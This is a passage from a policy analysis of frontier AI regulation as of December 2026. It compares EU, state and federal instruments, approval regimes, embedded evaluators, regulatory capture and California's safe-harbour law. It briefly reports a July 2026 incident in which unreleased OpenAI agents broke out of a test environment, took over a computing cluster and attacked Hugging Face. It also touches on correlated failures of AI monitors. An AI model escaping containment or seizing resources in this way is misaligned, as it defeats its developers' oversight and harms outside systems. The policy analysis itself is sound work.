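The Institute for Progress leaves out a power to block for a different reason. One of its five criteria for a good policy is that it should not create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. It prefers to agree in advance on thresholds for automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would consider encouraging it to move researchers and compute into safety work or products that use existing models. The institute does not ask anyone to commit to this yet. It also opposes a law forcing companies to publish the scientific measurements it wants to see, and would limit compulsory disclosure to risk management,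 incidents and documents describing how a model should behave.

These worries about regulators are sensible, but under either of the 2026 lists, a developer could follow every procedure and still take a dangerous step on its own judgement. Only the 2023 list includes the kind of veto that the argument for having rules first depends on.

### The law in December 2026

Six instruments matter most for frontier models in Europe and the United States. Three are state laws, of which only California's is in force.

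| Instrument | Whom it covers | Start | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Strictest duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 operations | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
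| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced hacking ability, if their makers volunteer | 2 June 2026 | None |
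| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | 29 September 2026 | None |

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law and carries the only serious fines. The maker of a model that poses systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*).

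For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. A $3 million fine in New York or Illinois would be about half an hour's revenue.

New York copied much of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison, describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, says that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York is also the only one of the three states with something close to a dedicated regulator, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, reports that developers will pay the office's running costs.

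Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but the developer must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the audits at January 2028, which is a long wait given how fast the technology is moving. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They have 72 hours to report a critical incident, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. A New York senator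 introduced a bill for outside verification in May 2026, according to the New York State Senate (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws as a de facto national standard because the developers operate across the country. That seems right, but the laws mostly require disclosure. A developer must describe how it handles catastrophic risk, and the state does not decide whether the description is good enough.

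#### The federal order and the accord

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals mainly with hacking. The National Security Agency leads a classified test of what models can do and decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, states that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or advance clearance of new models.

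*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the testing framework on schedule in August. Five weeks later, the White House still had not released it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train for them, but outsiders cannot judge whether the framework would catch anything while it is also secret.

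The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other weaknesses in the order. Major developers could decline to take part, 30 days could be too short, and the order relies on existing budgets. A later president could cancel it, as Trump did with President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The report also says that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. So the federal government can sometimes block access to a model without a regime, but companies cannot plan for such decisions because the criteria are not published.

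The accord of September 2026 calls for four layers of control at each company. Mascellino describes them as internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from everyone else. A company that followed this structure faithfully would probably be safer. But the accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

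The next table sets the six instruments against the checklist. "None" means that the instrument itself adds nothing, although other laws may still apply.

| Component | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Order 14409 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight of models and compute | Developers notify the Commission, which can inspect models | Public frameworks and reports, covering internal use | Same, plus registration with a state office | Similar, plus summaries of internal risk | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Reports to the company's own board |
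| Safety standard | Broad duties; code of practice fills in detail | Each developer writes its own | Each developer writes its own | Each developer writes its own, from 2028 | Classified test of hacking ability only | Companies to develop one together |
| Independent testing | Commission may evaluate models | Disclosure of any outside evaluators' role | Same as California | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Voluntary government tests | Outside auditor or evaluator |
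| Security of weights | Required | Developer describes its own measures | Same as California | Similar, from 2028 | General policy aim | None |
| Incident reporting | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 if danger is imminent | None for AI incidents | None to government |
| Power to block or stop | Commission can restrict market access | None | None | None | Does not authorise compulsory licensing | None |
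| Liability for harm | None | None | None; existing rights to sue remain | None; no private right to sue under the law | None | None |
| Funded regulator | AI Office | Existing state bodies | New office, paid for by developers | Existing state bodies; developers pay fees | Existing agencies, no new money | None |
| Whistleblowers | General EU whistleblower law | Protected | General employment law | Protected, with confidential channels | None | None |
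| Wider preparation | None | None | None | None | Defence of networks; a clearing house for software flaws | None |

#### Testing the table on the July incident

A table like this can make a regime look more complete than it is, so it helps to test it against the July 2026 incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased OpenAI models that had broken out of an internal test environment and taken over one of the company's computing clusters. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose this. The federal order would hardly have helped, since it covers models that a developer volunteers shortly before sharing them. The EU's strongest powers concern access to the market, and these models were not on the market.

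OpenAI's blueprint, published the month before, might also have missed the incident. It asked for reports on critical incidents "involving deployed models", which, read narrowly, excludes models still in testing. The accord now asks its signatories to prevent their models from hacking or entering systems they weren't meant to enter, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). That describes the right problem, but a signatory that fails has to explain the failure only to its own board.

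Congress could close this gap fairly easily. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would make developers report critical incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. Other bills would go further and require testing or approval before release.

### How the companies' own frameworks score

The state laws rely on frameworks that developers write for themselves, so what the laws achieve depends largely on the quality of those frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

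Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the median company could triple its score by making promises that its competitors had already made.

| Area | Median | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what the company does about a risk | 21% | 54% |
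| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: deciding how much risk is too much | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies have the least excuse. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Other high-risk industries have long had both, and neither requires a breakthrough in AI research.

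Some of the weaknesses would cause problems for any regulator. No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe". Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already thought of. Many said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let them all lower their standards together without breaking a promise.

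The exact percentages are only a rough guide. The study graded what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The scoring involved judgement, and the criteria came from an earlier framework that one of the study's authors had helped write. Unlike AI companies, nuclear operators have decades of accidents and near misses to learn from. The study also came out just before California's law took effect, so the companies may have rewritten their frameworks since. The comparison with the best existing promises is harder to dismiss, because it measures companies only against what at least one of them has already put in writing.

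The low scores point to an unfortunate incentive in the law. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The state can enforce a promise to stop training at a precise threshold much more easily than a promise to "consider appropriate measures," so the law makes careful companies easier to punish than vague ones unless regulators also set a minimum for what a framework must contain.

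### What no instrument supplies

Nobody has clear power to stop a dangerous training run or a company's internal use of a dangerous model. The EU comes closest, but its power to restrict a model's access to the market does little about a model its maker never sells. This is the most serious gap for anyone who worries about runaway automated research.

No instrument lets a regulator watch compute directly, either. Officials mostly rely on developers to tell them about models, so if one hides a large training run, it might go unnoticed until somebody leaks it. The 2023 list proposed making developers pay for the harm they cause, but none of the six instruments adds such a rule. New York leaves existing rights to sue unchanged, and Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Illinois legislators added an amendment clarifying that their law gives private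 citizens no new right to sue. Preparation in wider society is also patchy. The federal order covers cyberattacks, but nothing in the table covers engineered diseases.

With enough votes, a legislature could pass a liability rule, fund CAISI or create a power to halt training in a single session. Monitoring compute would take longer, and the Institute for Progress wants CAISI and industry to build prototypes first, including a data centre that outsiders can fully verify.

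The hardest part to supply is a public standard for how much risk is too much and how to measure it. The EU's duties are broad, the states leave the matter to developers, and the federal test is classified and covers only hacking. Copying the best company would not solve this, because even the best promises on analysing and evaluating risk add up to just 39%. A legislature could order a regulator to write the standard, but someone would still have to work out what it should be.

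## Requiring approval before training or release

Under an approval regime, a developer cannot train or release a model until a regulator agrees, so inaction blocks the model. This is the most direct way to put rules before development, but also the most demanding, because every decision depends on a public standard that does not yet exist.

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that developers struggle to keep a released model from causing harm, and that new abilities spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, possibly licensing. A year later, Carpenter and Ezell examined licensing in *An FDA for AI?*, named after the US Food and Drug Administration. They thought a regime copied straight from medicine would fit AI badly because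 the regulated product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread from one system to others, and many different actors handle a model between training and use.

### The steps of an approval

A developer has to know before it starts training a large model whether the law applies, so coverage has to depend on something known in advance, such as planned compute or the size of the company. The developer would file a plan stating how much compute it will use, what it expects the model to be able to do, how it will guard the weights and what results would make it stop. The regulator would then approve the plan, approve it with conditions or reject it.

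After training, the developer files again, with its own test results and a safety case. Outside evaluators test the model, ideally with its safeguards both on and off, to learn what it can do and how much the safeguards prevent. The regulator compares the findings with a written standard and must decide by a fixed date. If it refuses, the developer can fix the model and reapply, ask for a hearing or go to court.

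American regulators already run something like this for drugs, aircraft and reactors.

| | New drug | Airliner | Nuclear reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company files | A plan for human trials, then an application to sell | A design, and a plan for showing that it meets published rules | A safety analysis, traditionally once before building and again before operating |
| Who tests | The company, on patients, under the regulator's rules | The manufacturer, whose own staff do much of the checking on the regulator's behalf | The company's engineers, whose analysis the regulator's staff review |
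| Standard | Evidence that the drug works, with benefits that outweigh its risks | A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, roughly one in a billion flight hours | Adequate protection of public health and safety |
| If the regulator is late | No sale | No commercial flights | No construction or operation |

Under a 1938 law, an American drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market largely by asking for more data, which restarted the clock each time. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. OpenAI's blueprint is closer to the 1938 law than to the 1962 one, because it lets a developer release a model if the government's testers do not finish in time.

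Reactor licensing traditionally requires operators to get permission before they build anything. That is the most useful feature for anyone worried about runaway automated research, which approval at release could miss.

### What those industries can measure

A drug trial with a few thousand volunteers will reveal the common side effects because the drug sold in pharmacies is the same one that was tested, and most of the harm falls on the people who take it. AI developers, however, keep modifying a model after release, and its worst effects could fall on people who have never used it.

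Rare failures are a harder problem. If evaluators run a model 10,000 times and see nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous behaviour is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handles ten million requests a day could behave dangerously 3,000 times a day. The estimate also assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which evaluators can't take for granted.

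Aircraft makers have the same problem, since nobody can fly three billion trouble-free hours to show that the risk of failure is below one in a billion per hour. Instead, they calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only when both fail in the same hour, multiplying the two rates gives a risk of about one in ten billion per hour. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Developers can put several safeguards around a model, but two monitors built from similar models may well fail together, in which case multiplying their failure rates would understate the risk.

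Reactor licensing relies on an understanding of how accidents happen. Engineers can trace the path from a broken pipe to melted fuel and ask what would stop it at each point. A similar analysis is possible for AI misuse, because experts can list the steps in making a weapon and test how much a model helps with each. This analysis is much harder for loss of control and for AI that improves itself. Khan points out that neither has an accepted method of measurement, although both are central to what OpenAI wants the government to evaluate.

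Drug approval is also too slow a process for frontier models, which are out of date within months. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to go through American or European regulators.

Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could overcome some of the difficulties with requiring approval. If they are right, an approval requirement is likely to come after several years of lighter regulation, which is a problem for anyone who wants it in place before development goes any further.

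### The main American proposals

All of the main proposals in Washington let a developer release a model unless somebody intervenes or the developer has refused to cooperate, so none of them is a full approval regime.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), looks most like an approval requirement. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Over a full year, that minimum would come to only about 0.7% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year.

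The department would test the model and write a report, but after that it would have no power over the release. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release the model immediately after receiving an alarming report. The bill also sets no deadline for testing any particular model. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and the bill leaves open what happens if it takes longer. Read literally, the bill would block the release of every covered model until the programme existed, because developers could not take part in it before then, though a court might well reject that reading.

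The bill makes more sense as a way to find out what an approval regime should require. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing based on the test results. That is probably why MIRI, an institute that worries about human extinction, welcomes the bill as an institutional foundation in its post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025).

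Amodei makes a stronger demand in his June essay. He wants frontier models to be tested and audited as aircraft are, and their release "blocked or reversed" if they fall short. He explains that Anthropic had until then backed only transparency laws because rules written in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the real risks, which he considers visible now.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is less definite. Developers would engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk reports, question staff and publish a review. A government agency could then act on any of four violations:

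- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency might fine the developer or bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. It would restrict models already in use only in extreme cases. The framework lists these options without choosing among them. But it deals with delays better than OpenAI's blueprint does, because a rushed or missing evaluation would count against the developer.

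The main frontier safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Department of Commerce. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This would give officials a clear power to stop training runs, which they lack under existing law.

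A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Delay by officials would still favour the developer, who could carry on if an order lapsed.

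The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has a standard of sorts: whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is more than the state laws have, but it could be very permissive. A model that brings its users $10 billion of benefit a year would pass even with a 5% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss is $5 billion a year. The bill's emergency power, however, may be broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, but a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, so a Secretary could argue that many models qualify.

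### The leaked Anthropic draft

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set in California's law (50 casualties or $1 billion in damage), through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

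The draft angered people who had regarded Anthropic as an ally. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out their objections. Evaluators would certify themselves and would not need a licence. To block a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, and the states would lose their own frontier AI laws.

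Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, and with ways of handling containment failures and automated research that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Anthropic could fairly say that its June framework included going through a court as an option. But the framework also suggested exploring licences for evaluators, and it opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the framework's strongest measures, a standard the draft hardly meets.

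Anthropic's explanation changed. A spokesperson first defended the bill as the June proposals written as legislation. After the backlash, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino added that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz replied that whatever text a company circulates anchors the negotiation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that on 7 December Amodei said some congressional offices had asked for the text, his team had gone beyond its task, and he had not read the document himself. That answer is slightly alarming, given that he considers this legislation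 urgent. He also admitted mistakes in the process.

| Proposal | Who tests | Can the evaluator block a release? | If the evaluation is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Department of Energy | No, though a developer that refuses to take part may not release | No deadline for any one model; a developer that has cooperated may release |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Independent evaluator | No; an agency may impose penalties or bar further releases, perhaps only through a court | The agency may treat a missing or rushed evaluation as a violation |
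| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed evaluator, for the largest developers | No; the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model | Release does not wait for the evaluation |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | Registered evaluator | No; Commerce must persuade a court | Release does not wait for the evaluation |

It is reasonable for evaluators to advise and officials to decide. The bigger weakness of all these proposals is that an overworked or timid official could let a dangerous model through by doing nothing.

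None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three sponsors from each party. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites people on Capitol Hill who said that only a different bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing, had a chance before 2027.

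### Choosing the trigger

A regime needs to cover the dangerous models without covering more than its regulator can handle. Lawmakers have tried three kinds of criteria for deciding which models to cover.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Where it appears | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Hawley-Blumenthal and FRONTIER, 10^26; Anthropic's framework, 10^25 plus a size test | Models that reach high capability with little compute |
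| Capability | No | Executive Order 14409, for hacking only | Abilities that nobody tested for |
| Company size | Yes | FRONTIER's higher tiers; Anthropic's framework | Rich companies with little revenue, if revenue is a condition |

Training compute was the obvious threshold while larger training runs produced better models, but Kaplan's December 2026 figures undermine it. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would not count those as frontier models, however capable they were. Kaplan adds that public estimates of training compute have usually been too high, so a regulator that relied on outside estimates could believe the law covered models that were actually below the threshold.

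The FRONTIER Act would make this worse over time. It requires the new Under Secretary for AI Security to set thresholds that capture the models that present catastrophic risk, but allows them to be raised and not lowered. Suppose developers need a third as much compute each year to reach a given level of capability. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to approve it.

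Anthropic sets a lower threshold, 10^25, but adds a size test that leaves out universities and small firms. A developer is covered only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. FRONTIER's higher tiers instead require both revenue and spending. Its "very large" developers, the only ones that must retain an evaluator, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A company with $20 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell would fall outside that tier unless it had a rich affiliate, even though it might train a powerful model and keep it for internal research.

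Capability is what people care about, but nobody can measure it until a model exists, so it can't be the basis for permission to train. A capability trigger also requires somebody to test the models that might qualify. A sensible law would probably combine the triggers. A company's spending would determine whether it has to test its models, planned compute would give advance notice of large runs, and test results would determine which models need approval.

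### When the regulator cannot keep up

A regulator with too few people will either delay releases or let models out without properly checking them, depending on whether the law makes developers wait for approval. Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months, for a total of 30 a year, and one team needs six weeks to assess each model. Three teams can assess 26 a year, so after a year four models are waiting and a new submission faces a delay of about eight weeks. If developers have to wait, they will lobby hard for a looser test. If they can go ahead, four models reach the public before their assessments are finished, and developers learn that they benefit from cooperating slowly.

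These numbers are invented, but lawmakers take the problem seriously. The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The regulator also needs methods, which may take longer to get than money. FRONTIER would give officials 180 days to write both minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and licensing rules for evaluators. For comparison, Khan points to a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

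Delays in federal rulemaking are more dangerous if federal law overrides state law. If Congress cancels the state laws on the day it passes its own, and the federal rules arrive two years late, developers will face less regulation in the meantime than they do now. The obvious safeguard is to keep state laws in force until the federal regulator is operating.

The early signs of an overloaded regulator are that assessments get shorter while models get more capable, officials miss their own rule-making deadlines, and testers reuse the developers' tests because they have no time to write their own. Khan thinks that with about five frontier developers to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

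### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator would need less time to review a finished model if someone had monitored its development from the start. In September 2026, Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each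 of the four works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Some redaction is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon would be dangerous. Delay is more worrying, because a warning that appears two months late may describe a model that is already in use. Under one good safeguard in Anthropic's June framework, evaluators would state publicly whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they hid anything important.

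None of these evaluators can stop a company from training or releasing a model, and they have access because the companies agreed to it. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that this ruins the comparison with banking, where the government requires examiners to be present and they can impose heavy fines. FRONTIER would supply part of what he finds missing by requiring the largest developers to give their evaluator unredacted records at any time, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

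### Capture by the companies

Karpf also asks who pays the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that an evaluator with the same skills, working at the next desk for a fifth of the pay, will sooner or later apply to join the company. If the company instead pays the evaluator a matching salary, the evaluator depends on it for a living. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

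Competition between evaluators could do similar damage. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that under the leaked draft, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The aircraft regime is also a warning. American regulators let Boeing's own staff do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

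There are decent proposals for dealing with this. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, making them wait before they take a job with a developer, and having an agency rate them and assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment is probably the strongest of these, because developers could not reward lenient evaluators by choosing them. Under FRONTIER, an evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This punishes leniency, but evaluators may protect themselves by recording every conceivable doubt, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

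Incumbents can also capture a regime by making compliance too expensive for anyone else. Khan describes audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up meets when it tries to reach the frontier. Higher thresholds for requiring approval reduce this problem but exempt more models, so lawmakers can't fully prevent both capture and gaps in coverage.

Developers may have captured their evaluators if the evaluators never attach conditions to approvals, if a developer's results improve whenever it changes evaluator, or if senior staff keep moving between evaluators and developers. Another sign would be large developers lobbying for a requirement that they already meet and their smaller rivals do not. An approval rate near 100% would be weaker evidence, because developers might be submitting good models.

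### Political abuse

A government that can block dangerous models can also use that power to punish a company that has annoyed it. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the administration ordered it to suspend access to one of its models in June 2026. Hashim reads the leaked draft as a company trying to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. That may well be right, and the fear is legitimate even if the draft was a poor response to it.

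To protect developers, Anthropic's framework would let the agency act only on specified violations, never on its own estimate of the risk. The agency would have to hold models of similar capability to the same standard, and developers could go quickly to court. FRONTIER would instead require the Secretary to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. But the Secretary is a political appointee and would also appoint the Under Secretary who licenses the evaluators, so one loyal official could influence both the evidence and the decision.

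If officials abuse their power, there should be signs of it. They might refuse to publish their reasons, treat two models with similar test results differently, or lift an order after the company makes a concession unrelated to safety. Outsiders can spot these signs only if evaluators publish their findings, which is another reason redactions matter.

Every safeguard against abuse also slows down an honest regulator. The leaked draft would cause the most delay, because Commerce would have to win in court before it could stop a model, and by then somebody might have published the weights. Under FRONTIER, the regulator would act first and defend its decision within weeks, which seems better suited to an emergency. But this still depends on judges being able to tell a justified order from a vindictive one, which will be difficult until there is a public standard to compare the order with.

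## Offering legal protection in return for meeting a standard

Instead of blocking AI models until they are approved, a government can reward developers who meet a standard, usually with protection from lawsuits or fines. This arrangement, called a legal safe harbour, is voluntary, so it can't hold back a developer who would rather risk going to court. On its own, it therefore does little for anyone who wants rules in place first. But it may help produce the public standard that an approval regime lacks, because it gives companies a reason to work with whoever is writing the standard.

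### California's bargain, and how it shrank

A legal safe harbour has to specify which liability it removes, what a developer must do to qualify, who certifies that the developer has done it, and how the protection can be lost. The original version of California's SB 813 covered all four, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators.

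A developer with a certified model could defeat any claim for personal injury or property damage, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally. To earn the certificate, the developer had to show "heightened care" and follow best practices. The state's attorney general would choose private bodies, for three years at a time, to decide what that required and issue the certificates. A certifier could withdraw a certificate, and the attorney general could drop a certifier that had misled the state, lost its independence or certified a model that went on to cause significant harm.

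The protection also covered companies that used a certified model. The committee imagined a firm that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and sends its cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the firm nor the developer. Such a firm would be better off not looking for problems, since nobody could then show that it had caused harm on purpose.

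The certifiers were another weak point. They would audit their own independence, and the attorney general could not change their plans. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and expected only a handful of bodies to qualify.

Legislators weakened the protection in stages.

| Version of SB 813 | What a certificate or audit does for a developer in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats the claim, unless the harm was intentional |
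| Amendment agreed in April 2025 | Creates a presumption that the developer took due care, which the victim can rebut with evidence |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Counts as relevant evidence |

GovBuddy's *SB 813* reproduces the final text, which makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm and does not require developers to have one. A state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". These organisations may charge the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

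The best-known American attempt at a legal safe harbour for AI developers has become a scheme for recognising good auditors. It gives developers very little in court that they did not already have. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that a company could already cite its compliance with a sound standard as evidence of care.

The scheme may still be useful, because somebody has to be able to check compliance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which industry groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". Those groups were arguing against an audit bill, but they had a point about the lack of standards and qualified people.

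Other states are taking similar steps. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in 2026, according to Fathom, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study, due in November 2026. Bills in the Minnesota and Ohio legislatures would license verifiers, and the Ohio bill went to a committee in February 2026, according to BillTrack50. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* now presents legal protection as an extra that a state could add to a voluntary certificate.

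A much shorter bargain came from the investor Hunter Walk, in *Instead of Asking AI Companies to ‘SLOW DOWN’ We Should Encourage Them*, the 2023 post that offered legal protection as an alternative to a pause. Developers would get 12 months of protection if they met four conditions:

- They let people check whether a website was in the training data.
- They gave researchers samples of users' prompts.
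- They documented how they dealt with abuse.
- They kept measures of quality that an auditor could inspect.

Start-ups and researchers whose systems get little public use would be exempt if they acted in good faith. After a year, the government could extend the arrangement, revise it or replace it with ordinary regulation.

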